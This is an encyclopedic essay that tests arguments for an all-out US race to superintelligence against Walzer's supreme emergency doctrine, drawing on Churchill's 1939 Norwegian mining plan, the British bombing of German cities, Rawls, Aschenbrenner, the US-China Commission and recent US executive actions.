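# Supreme emergency arguments for an all-out AI race

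## Where the supreme emergency doctrine comes from and what it requires

In the ethics of war, a supreme emergency is an imminent danger of an extreme kind that, on some accounts, permits a political community to do what law and morality otherwise forbid. The phrase comes from Winston Churchill, and the American political philosopher Michael Walzer turned it into a doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). His model case was Britain between 1940 and 1942, when Nazi Germany had beaten France and looked likely to win the war. He concluded that British leaders were right to bomb German civilians deliberately during those two years, but that doing so was still a crime.

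Some officials, executives and writers now often argue that a rival state may soon build AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and that their own country must build it first, with crash programmes, secrecy and weaker safety rules wherever these save time. Hardly any of them use the words "supreme emergency", so reading their case that way means reconstructing it. The reconstruction is fair only if it holds the argument to the doctrine's intended requirements, which are much stricter than the phrase suggests.

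### The rules the doctrine overrides

Just war theory, the tradition in which Walzer writes, separates the question of when a state may go to war from the question of how it may fight. It has two main rules for fighting. *Discrimination* means that armies may attack only legitimate military targets, as *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015) puts it, and *proportionality* means that the damage must not be out of scale with the military gain. Noncombatant immunity, the rule that civilians may never be deliberately attacked, follows from discrimination. But under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, a commander who bombs an arms factory and foresees that people next door will die has not broken this rule, because he was not aiming at them. Walzer thinks this is too lenient on commanders, and adds that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians.

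The rule against attacking civilians also has legal force. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, traces it through the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the statute of the International Criminal Court. Under that statute, leaders of member states would face charges for ordering a direct attack on civilians, whatever their reason. Theorists disagree about whether the moral rule is equally strict. Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some consider it absolute, while others allow leaders to override it, but only in extreme circumstances. Walzer is the best-known theorist who allows exceptions.

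Neutrality is a separate protection, which gives a state that stays out of a war the right to have the warring parties keep out of its territory. When Churchill first wrote of a supreme emergency, he had in mind the rights of a neutral country, not the lives of enemy civilians.

### Churchill and the Norwegian ore

In the autumn of 1939 Churchill was First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy. German war industry relied largely on Swedish iron ore. In winter, when the Baltic port of Lulea froze, the ore went by rail to Narvik in Norway and then by ship down the Norwegian coast, through territorial waters that the Royal Navy could not enter without violating Norway's neutrality. Churchill wanted to mine those waters and force the ore ships out to sea. He raised the plan in Cabinet in September. His colleagues agreed about the problem but would not act.

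On 16 December Churchill tried again with a printed note, held by the Churchill Archives Centre (1939) as Cabinet paper WP(39)162 and reprinted after the war in *The Gathering Storm* (Churchill, 1948). Most of the note concerns tonnages, ports and likely German replies, and the moral argument comes at the end. He wrote that Britain was fighting to restore the rule of law and to protect small countries, and that its defeat would bring "an age of barbaric violence" fatal to the independence of every small state in Europe. He argued that Britain therefore had a right, even a duty, to set aside for a time some of the conventions of the law it was defending. "The letter of the law must not in supreme emergency obstruct" those whose task is to protect and enforce it. He called the proposed breach "technical" and said it would not lose Britain any neutral country's good will so long as it involved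 no inhumanity.

Popular accounts often credit the phrase to Churchill's broadcast of 19 May 1940, nine days after he became prime minister, and Bellamy ties it to the bombing of German cities. The note is five months older than the broadcast and has nothing to do with bombing. In the broadcast, Churchill used the phrase to describe the coming battle for Britain and to demand the last ounce of effort from his own people. Walzer later connected it to the bombing, so the standard example of a supreme emergency is partly a reconstruction.

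The Cabinet discussed the note on 22 December and again gave no order to mine. It relented in the spring, and British ships laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day. Churchill had not known that on 14 December, two days before the date on his note, Hitler had told his high command to prepare an operation in Norway. In February Hitler told the general he had picked to lead it that he had heard the English meant to land and that he wanted "to be there before them". Both governments acted partly out of fear that the other would move first. At Nuremberg the Allies charged German leaders with planning an aggressive war against Norway. In 1949 Lord Hankey, a former secretary to the Cabinet, asked whether the tribunal had ever seen Churchill's note, and the government replied that it could find no trace of this (Hansard 1949).

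Walzer finds two arguments in the note. The first is what he calls the sliding scale, on which the more just a side's cause is, the more it may do. He rejects it because the justice of Britain's cause did not weaken the rights of Norwegians, who had attacked nobody and whose lives the plan endangered. The second is the emergency argument, on which Norwegians keep their full rights but the danger overrides them. Walzer accepts the form of this argument but denies that it fitted the facts, and he calls the mining "a piece of expediency". In the winter of 1939 no Allied army had fought a battle, and the British had full confidence in their navy and wanted a quick win.

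That verdict should worry anyone who makes a similar claim. On Walzer's reading, Churchill was wrong to call it an emergency when he did, even though he was right about how bad the enemy was and right that a catastrophe was coming. He did not foresee the particular catastrophe that came, and he overestimated what the ore was worth to Germany, but his estimates were honest and Hitler shared them.

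### The bombing of German cities, 1940–45

The case that Walzer does accept began some months later. In June 1940, the month France fell, the orders of the Royal Air Force (RAF) still required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and prohibited indiscriminate bombing. By September the army had left the continent and no other British force could strike at Germany itself, and Churchill was telling his colleagues that the bombers alone offered "the means of victory". In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received instructions to aim at the centre of a city. Bellamy shows that Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the RAF, had argued since the end of the First World War for attacks on the enemy's population and its morale.

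In 1941 the Butt Report, named after the civil servant who compiled it, compared bomber crews' claims with photographs from their raids. Walzer gives the result without naming the report. About two-thirds of the aircraft sent out succeeded in attacking their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point, which is roughly two in nine of all the aircraft sent. Once planners knew this, they could no longer honestly use double effect to defend a raid by saying that they were aiming at a factory and that hitting the houses around it was a regrettable side effect, because the raid would most likely destroy the houses and leave the factory standing. The RAF could stop attacking German towns and perhaps use its aircraft to support the army, as many officers urged, or it could aim at what it was able to hit.

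Britain chose to aim at cities. Early in 1942 new orders named built-up areas as the aiming points and expressly excluded dockyards and aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued in a memo that year that raids on working-class housing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943 and so break its morale. Other scientists disputed his calculations. Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command at about the same time and led it until the end of the war. He oversaw its heaviest raids, including the one that burned much of Hamburg in July 1943.

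The number of people killed is uncertain. Walzer writes that the British policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey of 1945 gave almost the same figures for all Allied bombing, so the British share must have been smaller. Walzer also writes that the attack on Dresden in February 1945 killed about 100,000 people, but a commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that it killed at most 25,000. Neither correction changes his argument, which depends on when the killing was done and why.

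Walzer dates the emergency from the defeat of France in 1940 to the summer of 1942, a period when, he writes, the German armies were "everywhere triumphant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* says that he gives no date and suggests the end of 1941, but the dates are in his book. His main evidence for the end date is a statement Churchill made in July 1942. Churchill said that Britain had relied on bombing when it fought alone, and that the losses Russia had inflicted on the German army and America's entry into the war had since opened "other possibilities". Churchill added that the bombing should still grow, but Walzer thinks it should have stopped then. The great majority of the civilian deaths came later, and in his view they had no moral justification and probably no military one.

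Harris and others first defended the bombing of cities as the only way to avoid losing the war. After 1942 they argued that it would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths overall. Walzer rejects this later argument even if the estimate is correct, because the chance to end a war sooner is not an emergency. Churchill eventually had doubts too, and after Dresden he wrote that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts".

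Given these dates, the explicit policy of aiming at housing overlapped with the emergency for about half a year, and the force that Britain built because of the emergency killed most of its victims after the emergency had passed.

### Walzer's conditions

Walzer writes that "emergency" and "crisis" are cant words that prepare people for acts of brutality, and that every army in trouble uses them. He still keeps the concept of supreme emergency because he thinks a danger occasionally deserves the name. To qualify, the danger must be both imminent and serious in nature.

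Walzer spends more effort on the seriousness of the danger than on its closeness, because people at war tend to treat closeness alone as enough. Stanley Baldwin, then a leading member of the British government, predicted in 1932 that no treaty against bombing would hold, since a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer answers that this is false of individuals, who often accept risk or death rather than attack bystanders, and that for states it depends on what defeat would bring. Defeat can mean a lost province, a humiliated government, reparations, a new constitution, the end of national independence, or the murder of millions. Walzer requires a danger "of an unusual and horrifying kind" and uses Nazism as the extreme case.

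The lower limit is harder to identify. Walzer first considers a threat to everyone, as Nazism was, and then asks whether a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would be enough. He answers yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". He admits that he cannot fully explain why a community may do what a private person may not, since someone facing a murderer has no right to kill a third party to escape. He rejects the obvious explanation, that a nation outnumbers the victims, because it would give large nations wider rights than small ones. He falls back on the view that the survival and freedom of political communities are the highest values of international society. But a people under foreign domination may lose its freedom and still survive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Walzer conflates the massacre of a community's members with the disruption of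 its way of life. Any argument about a rival's power therefore depends heavily on whether the rival threatens a people's survival or its freedom.

The imminence requirement is clearer. Bellamy takes Walzer to mean that the danger must be present and real, so fear of a future danger is not enough, and that it must be so close that leaders have no alternative left.

The doctrine also requires that a state have no reasonable chance of winning any other way. Walzer writes that recognising a terrible threat "neither compels nor permits attacks on the innocent" while the state can still fight and win by other methods.

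The measure must also stand some chance of working. Walzer describes the leader as wagering a certain crime, the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil" that the crime may or may not prevent. He asks the reader to suppose that without the bombers the probability of Germany's eventual defeat would be "radically reduced". He declines to give numbers, but his argument compares the chance of averting the disaster with the measure to the chance without it, and the gap has to be wide. The doctrine does not justify a measure that makes little difference, however monstrous the enemy. It is doubtful whether the British bombing met this test. Bellamy calls it ineffective and points out that German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942, although this does not show how much higher production would have been without the raids.

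Since nobody can know beforehand how a wager will turn out, Walzer also sets requirements for the person who makes it. The leader must have studied the case as closely as possible, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and the perception of danger must not be "hysterical or self-serving". A leader who does all this and wins may still have been wrong, because the war might have been won without the crime.

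William Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) defends the doctrine and describes it as "tightly cabined". Lund says the exemption applies only to nations fighting a just war, and only to attacks genuinely necessary to avoid a defeat that is both imminent and morally disastrous. Critics reply that such an exception undoes the rule, and that every leader would claim it.

### The guilt that remains

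Unlike someone who simply weighs consequences, Walzer holds that bombing people is still wrong in a real emergency, and that the emergency does not reduce the rights of the people being bombed. This is the idea of dirty hands, that a leader may have to do a real wrong for the community's sake and remains guilty of it. Machiavelli taught that princes must learn how not to be good. Walzer took the term "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre for a 1973 essay.

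Walzer's early version of the doctrine was far more permissive than his later one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1973 essay includes a politician who promises school building contracts to a corrupt ward boss in return for votes, and a leader who has a suspect tortured in the hope of saving hundreds of people from a terrorist attack. Neither case involves a threat to a nation's existence. His 1988 lecture "Emergency Ethics" rules out dirty hands when anything less than "the ongoingness of the community" is at stake. It also explains more fully why leaders may act immorally at all. Walzer argues that no government may put the life of its community at risk while any action remains, even an immoral one, that would avoid or reduce the risk, because avoiding such risks is "what political leaders are for". Rights come first in ordinary times, and a "utilitarianism of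 extremity" takes over only while the danger lasts. Walzer considered the loss of a community the greatest loss imaginable, except for the destruction of humanity.

Philosophers have complained that Walzer's position makes no sense, since an act cannot be both wrong and the right thing to do. He wants a justification that admits fault, which normally only an excuse does. The idea also has a practical side. After the war the government declined to honour Harris as it honoured other commanders, and on Bellamy's account Walzer thought this was right, because a country that has done such a thing should not celebrate it. This was a light penalty, and it fell on the commander rather than on the ministers whose policy he had carried out.

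The narrowing of the doctrine between 1973 and 1988 matters when people apply it away from the battlefield. Secrecy or a shortened safety test is a much smaller wrong than burning a city, and somebody might fairly suggest that smaller wrongs need smaller emergencies. Walzer would have been open to that in 1973, but not later. Even in 1977 he held Churchill's plan for a few minefields to the same two criteria as the bombing, because the plan risked the lives of people who had not agreed to it. But much of what a government does in a hurry, such as paying for laboratories or guarding its secrets, wrongs nobody and needs no special permission. The doctrine applies only to emergency measures, meaning acts that would be wrong or unlawful in normal times and that people defend by pointing to the emergency.

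### Rawls's version

The American political philosopher John Rawls adopted Walzer's exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) and, as Bellamy notes, used it to condemn the atomic attacks on Japan. He agreed that Britain could rightly bomb German cities for a time, but he dated that period more loosely than Walzer did, from the fall of France until Russia had clearly beaten off the first German assault in late 1941, or perhaps until the end of the battle of Stalingrad in February 1943.

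Rawls differs more from Walzer over what must be at stake and who may plead it. For Walzer the threat is to a community, whatever its form of government, and the extermination of one people is enough. Rawls described Nazism as an incalculable moral and political evil for civilised life everywhere, and stressed that the place of constitutional democracy in Europe's history depended on the outcome of the war. He also reserved the exemption for what he called well-ordered peoples, roughly those that respect human rights at home and do not wage aggressive war, so Germany could not have claimed it even if its position and Britain's had been reversed in 1940. Lasting guilt does not have the same role for Rawls as for Walzer, because Rawls presents the exemption as part of what justice allows.

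Rawls's version is easier for a democracy to invoke against an authoritarian rival, because it settles in advance that only the democracy may claim an emergency. But it is also stricter about the threat, which must extend well beyond the country that invokes the doctrine.

### A checklist

Taken together, these writers require eight things of a leader who takes an emergency measure.

1. The cause is just: the community is defending itself or others against aggression, and is not seeking gain.
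2. The danger is of an extreme kind, such as massacre, enslavement or the end of the community, and not an ordinary defeat or loss of standing.
3. The danger is imminent: present and close, and not a forecast of what a rival might one day do.
4. Nothing else will work: no permissible course has a reasonable chance of averting the disaster.
5. The measure might work: it makes a large difference to the chance of averting the disaster.
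6. The judgement is honest: leaders have studied the case, taken the best advice and searched for alternatives, and their alarm is neither hysterical nor self-serving.
7. The permission ends when the danger recedes or another way opens, even if the measure would still be useful.
8. The wrong remains a wrong: leaders admit it, do not pretend that the victims had lost their rights, and answer for it afterwards.

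Walzer states conditions 2 to 4 explicitly. Conditions 5 to 7 come from how he describes the wager and when he says it ended, condition 8 from his account of dirty hands, and condition 1 from Lund's summary. Rawls would drop or weaken condition 8 and add that only a well-ordered people may invoke the doctrine.

### Terms from the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an all-out AI race, a state tries to reach the most powerful AI before its rivals and puts speed ahead of other concerns.

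None of these implies the next. A state could build AGI first and gain no decisive strategic advantage if its rivals followed within months or could steal the result. A state can also race all-out while being wrong about how close AGI is, just as the United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was never close to having one.

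## The case that a rival's lead in AI is an emergency

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case that the United States must win a race to superintelligence. His argument appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a crash programme to build AGI. President Donald Trump has said repeatedly in 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. Of the three, only Aschenbrenner describes anything close to a supreme emergency. The Commission and Trump say that the United States must win the race but give far fewer reasons.

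### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner opens with a passage from Churchill's 1924 essay on the weapons of the future, not from the note on Norwegian ore. He claims that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

He first distinguishes superintelligence from other technologies that states compete over. If the United States fell behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft, it could compensate in other areas, so a lead in these is "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary". But superintelligence would speed up research in every military field at once. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each far better than the best human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

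Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such a lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition beat them in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided bombs, sensors and early stealth aircraft, and stresses that none of these was godlike. If superintelligence squeezes decades of progress into a few years, he argues, a country that gets it one to three years before its rival could have as large an advantage as the coalition had. If AI systems improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

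A country with nuclear weapons would normally be safe from this sort of defeat, because it could destroy the winner. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove that protection. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures to defeat such methods.

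Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent for the first time. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or turn on them. A ruler with obedient robot forces, and with AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty, would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are and wants to keep the institutions that let people find and correct their mistakes, so his argument does not depend on American values being superior.

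He also admits that he does not know what the Chinese government intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. He argues instead from its record of detaining a million Uyghurs, suppressing Hong Kong, conducting mass surveillance and threatening Taiwan. He therefore claims only that a Chinese victory would carry an unacceptable risk of lasting tyranny. This weaker claim can still fit Walzer's doctrine, because Walzer's leader is not certain what will happen either. The danger would also reach well beyond the United States, as Rawls requires.

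In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese laboratories were well behind, but he described how they could catch up. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, though they cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States had. It could also steal what it lacked, because American laboratories guarded their research badly. He warned that these laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they locked down, a period that ended in June 2026.

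Aschenbrenner calls the idea of an AI treaty fanciful. He says arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AGI is decisive, a country that secretly broke the agreement could win everything, and each side would expect the other to try. The emergency case would fail if a treaty could work, so it depends heavily on this argument.

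He also uses the danger of AI itself as a reason to race. He thinks it will be hard to keep control of systems far more intelligent than people, and that developers may need to stop for perhaps six months at a critical point. A country two years ahead could do this without losing its lead, but he expects that a country only two months ahead would race on with "no holds barred" for fear of its rival. He wants the United States to get far enough ahead to slow down later, and to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

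His proposals in the chapter are fairly modest. He wants tight security at the laboratories, computing centres on American soil, and cooperation between AI companies and the military. Few of these are emergency measures. He does not ask for weaker safety rules, and he wants to prevent the reckless sprint he describes. Anyone who cites him to support cutting safety work needs an argument he does not give.

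Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in AGI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an investment fund for it alongside the essays. This interest bears on whether his alarm meets Walzer's test of honest judgement, though it does not make him wrong.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

All twelve members of the Commission voted for its *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on 19 November 2024. The Commission marked ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. In the first of these, it asks Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence.

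It proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that makes American suppliers fill defence orders before others. The recommendation itself includes no reasons for the race and no claim of an emergency.

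Two commissioners explained their thinking to Axios (2025) the following February. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said it was critical for the United States to move first. He compared the plan to the Apollo programme as well as the Manhattan Project, because the government had carried out both through contracts with industry. When the interviewer asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". That is a reason to prefer an American win to a Chinese one, but it does not show that the United States must win at any cost or that losing would be permanent.

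Kuiken also told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to fund research, but it is useless as a test for an emergency. The absence of a warning from the agencies would count for as much as a warning, so no evidence could show that the danger was not imminent. Walzer faulted Churchill for something much milder, claiming an emergency in 1939 before the danger had come.

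The other commissioner, vice chair Randall Schriver, said he thought the administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" and that complacency worried him more. Neither man told Axios that the race required the government to set aside laws or safety rules.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump has gone further than the Commission in claiming that the result will be final. In July 2026 he said that AI would matter more in the long run than the internet and that the United States had to stay ahead of China (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). That month he told reporters that whoever won the race was "probably going to win, period". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary, criticised the remark.

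Trump put the case most bluntly on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the rate at which AI becomes more capable. Reporters asked Trump whether the industry needed stricter regulation or a slower pace. He answered that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, although he accepted that the authorities could put guardrails on AI. He also argued that winning would help with the dangers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim, but he explains that a lead would help by letting the leader stop and work on safety.

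Later that month Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control AI" and would not "stifle" a technology that might be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets (2026) reports that he said at a White House event that there was no second place, only winning or losing, but gave no date or conditions for the contest.

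These remarks leave out what China would do if it won, the most important part of an emergency argument. On 13 September Trump also said that Beijing had been "very fair with us over the last number of years" and that the two countries would get along. He was expecting a visit from the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so he may have been speaking diplomatically, but his comments are hard to reconcile with the belief that a Chinese victory would end American self-government.

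Technology companies and investors have also expressed that belief. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes an essay in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says the greatest risk of AI is that China, rather than America and the West, will dominate it. The paper also reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. OpenAI has therefore argued that some regulation, for instance of the use of copyrighted material, would damage America's chances against China.

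In September 2026, Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Anews reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported a more controlled pace. One can consistently want democracies to be first and want all of them to go more slowly, but only if they can safely give up some of their lead. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writing in August 2026 about the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". That is a case for competing hard, but it does not in itself imply that survival is at stake.

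### The argument in premises

At full strength, the emergency argument for racing has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI is near.
2. Whoever has it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A hostile winner would end self-government for good.
4. The rival is racing, or soon will be.
5. Ordinary limits, such as safety rules, slow us enough that we would lose.
6. Therefore the limits give way.

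Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct their opponents' view from four assumptions that correspond roughly to the first four premises. Their third assumption, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets the advantage, is broader than the third premise. The fifth premise turns an argument for effort into an argument for exemptions, and advocates defend it least. The table compares what each advocate has said in the statements above.

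| Step | Aschenbrenner | The Commission and its members | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is near | Argues it: "strikingly plausible" by 2027 | Assume it, with no date | Gives no date |
| 2. Decisive advantage | Argues it at length | Kuiken calls being first critical | Asserts it |
| 3. Permanent end of self-government | Argues it, as a risk | Kuiken prefers an American winner | Leaves it out |
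| 4. Rival racing | Expects it once China's leaders take AGI seriously | Kuiken assumes China may surprise | Says a race is on and America leads |
| 5. Limits cost the race | Hints at it: slow permits, a less cautious rival | Leave it out | Implies it when he rejects a slowdown |
| 6. Limits give way | Leaves it out | Leave it out | Rejects international controls but accepts some guardrails |

There is also a gap between the first premise and the second. AGI roughly as good as the best people would be enormously useful, but Aschenbrenner's military predictions are about superintelligence. He connects them through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI researchers. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he estimates that it would take about a year to get from AGI to systems vastly superior to humans.

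The argument depends on its fourth premise more than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. On these numbers a country should race even when it knows its rival will not, because 4 is more than 3. But a country that does this is seeking dominance, and the supreme emergency doctrine covers only defence. Someone who honestly pleads an emergency should rank mutual restraint above racing alone. If those two scores are swapped, the country does best by doing whatever its rival does. The case for racing then depends on what the rival is doing, and Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

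Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a moral principle that lets survival override other limits. None of these advocates states one, although Aschenbrenner's language suggests it. If they borrowed it from the supreme emergency doctrine, they would have to show that no treaty or slower programme could work, that breaking a limit would make a large difference, and that they would restore it afterwards. Aschenbrenner argues for the first and gives part of an argument for the second. The others say almost nothing about any of the three, at least in these statements.

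### The weaker claim that a lead is useful

Many claims about an AI race do not depend on there being an emergency. The Commission's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and benefit economically far into this century. In its 2025 report, the Commission makes a similar claim about AI and quantum technology together, including that the leader would control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by one of the Commission's research working groups, describes a contest with no end point. It argues that China can build lasting advantages by using open AI models across its factories and gathering data from them, even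 if American controls on chips succeed.

These are good reasons to spend money, train engineers and restrict some exports, but they do not justify breaking a serious moral rule, because falling behind in this way is what Walzer would call an ordinary defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly do not count a view as AGI racing unless it includes a decisive strategic advantage, since a race needs a definite end and the pursuit of gross domestic product has none. A speaker can easily switch between the two claims, using the benefits of a lead to make the race sound reasonable and the fear of domination to make its harms sound acceptable.

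### The claim that morality does not bind states

An advocate could avoid the doctrine's conditions by denying that states have moral duties. This is the strong form of realism, which Walzer attacks in the opening chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars*. If it is true, a state has no duties to override, so it needs no emergency to justify racing and owes no apology for it. A realist of this kind would race for a small advantage as readily as for survival, if racing served the state's interests.

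Aschenbrenner is not a realist of this kind. He appeals to freedom and democracy, and thinks a victorious America should leave other countries alone. The view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack also differs from realism, although they define it in terms of national self-interest. It holds that racing would be good for the country and leaves open whether racing would be right. They note that the moral version needs the further claim that the world would be much better off if one side won rather than the other.

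### The phrase "supreme emergency"

Aschenbrenner never writes "supreme emergency" or mentions Walzer. Neither do Rendall and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on the dangers of an AI race has more than a hundred footnotes. A general web search in October 2026 found no author who uses the phrase or mentions Walzer when discussing AI competition, though it could easily have missed an academic journal article.

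Some writers come close to a supreme emergency argument without using the term. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" that would let the "Free World" win the AGI race and also avert the existential risks the winner would still face. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. That reasoning is a supreme emergency argument, and much more extreme than Walzer's, because it would put all of humanity at risk.

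## What the emergency claim has been used to set aside

Since January 2025, the US government and one leading AI company have cited urgency to loosen, or try to loosen, various limits. The government declared a legal emergency only over energy. On other matters, officials spoke of races and war but relied on ordinary powers. The company did not claim an emergency.

### Crash programmes

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, on 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission had asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train models on it, and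 build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. In *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the energy secretary, Chris Wright, compared the effort to the Apollo programme as well. The department said it aimed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

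The Manhattan Project hid its spending from most of Congress and evicted residents of Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium there. Trump compares Genesis to that project but took no such powers for it. The comparison is his only appeal to emergency, and the programme needs no exemptions. He cites no emergency statute, tells agencies to stay within existing law and whatever money Congress provides, and requires a yearly report on results. He does not mention AGI or name a rival country.

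The energy emergency, by contrast, is a formal legal claim. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. He used the National Emergencies Act, which lets a president unlock special powers and renew them each year. He wrote that the country's energy supply fell far short of its needs, that hostile foreign actors had targeted its infrastructure, and that its technological lead depended on a reliable grid. The order does not mention AI, but the next day Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the builders of Stargate, at the launch of that plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

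Trump mostly loosened environmental limits. He told agencies to use the emergency routes through the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, and in April 2025 the Department of the Interior cut its fullest environmental reviews from about two years to 28 days. The Department of Energy also used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress wrote for wars and sudden shortages of electricity. Under that section, in May 2025, it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its owner planned to close it, and it has since renewed the 90-day order. In a separate order in April, Trump had partly blamed AI data centres for rising electricity demand, but the plant supplies the whole regional grid, so data centres are only one beneficiary.

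Even this formal emergency fits Walzer's conditions badly. Trump's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that every permissible option would fail. Fifteen states sued in May 2025, arguing that there was no emergency.

### Secrecy

Official secrecy about AI has so far mostly followed existing rules. The Genesis order requires strict vetting of the platform's users and compliance with the usual classification rules, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 lists further projects in a classified annex. Neither classifies research that is now public.

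In his chapter on the security of AI laboratories, Aschenbrenner says that researchers should eventually work in sealed rooms like those intelligence agencies use, hold security clearances, and accept constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave their jobs. He wants to prevent theft by China. He recalls that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements on graphite, while German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water and lost time. Szilard and Fermi kept quiet by choice, whereas restrictions on leaving a job would be an emergency measure if the government imposed them on people who never agreed to them.

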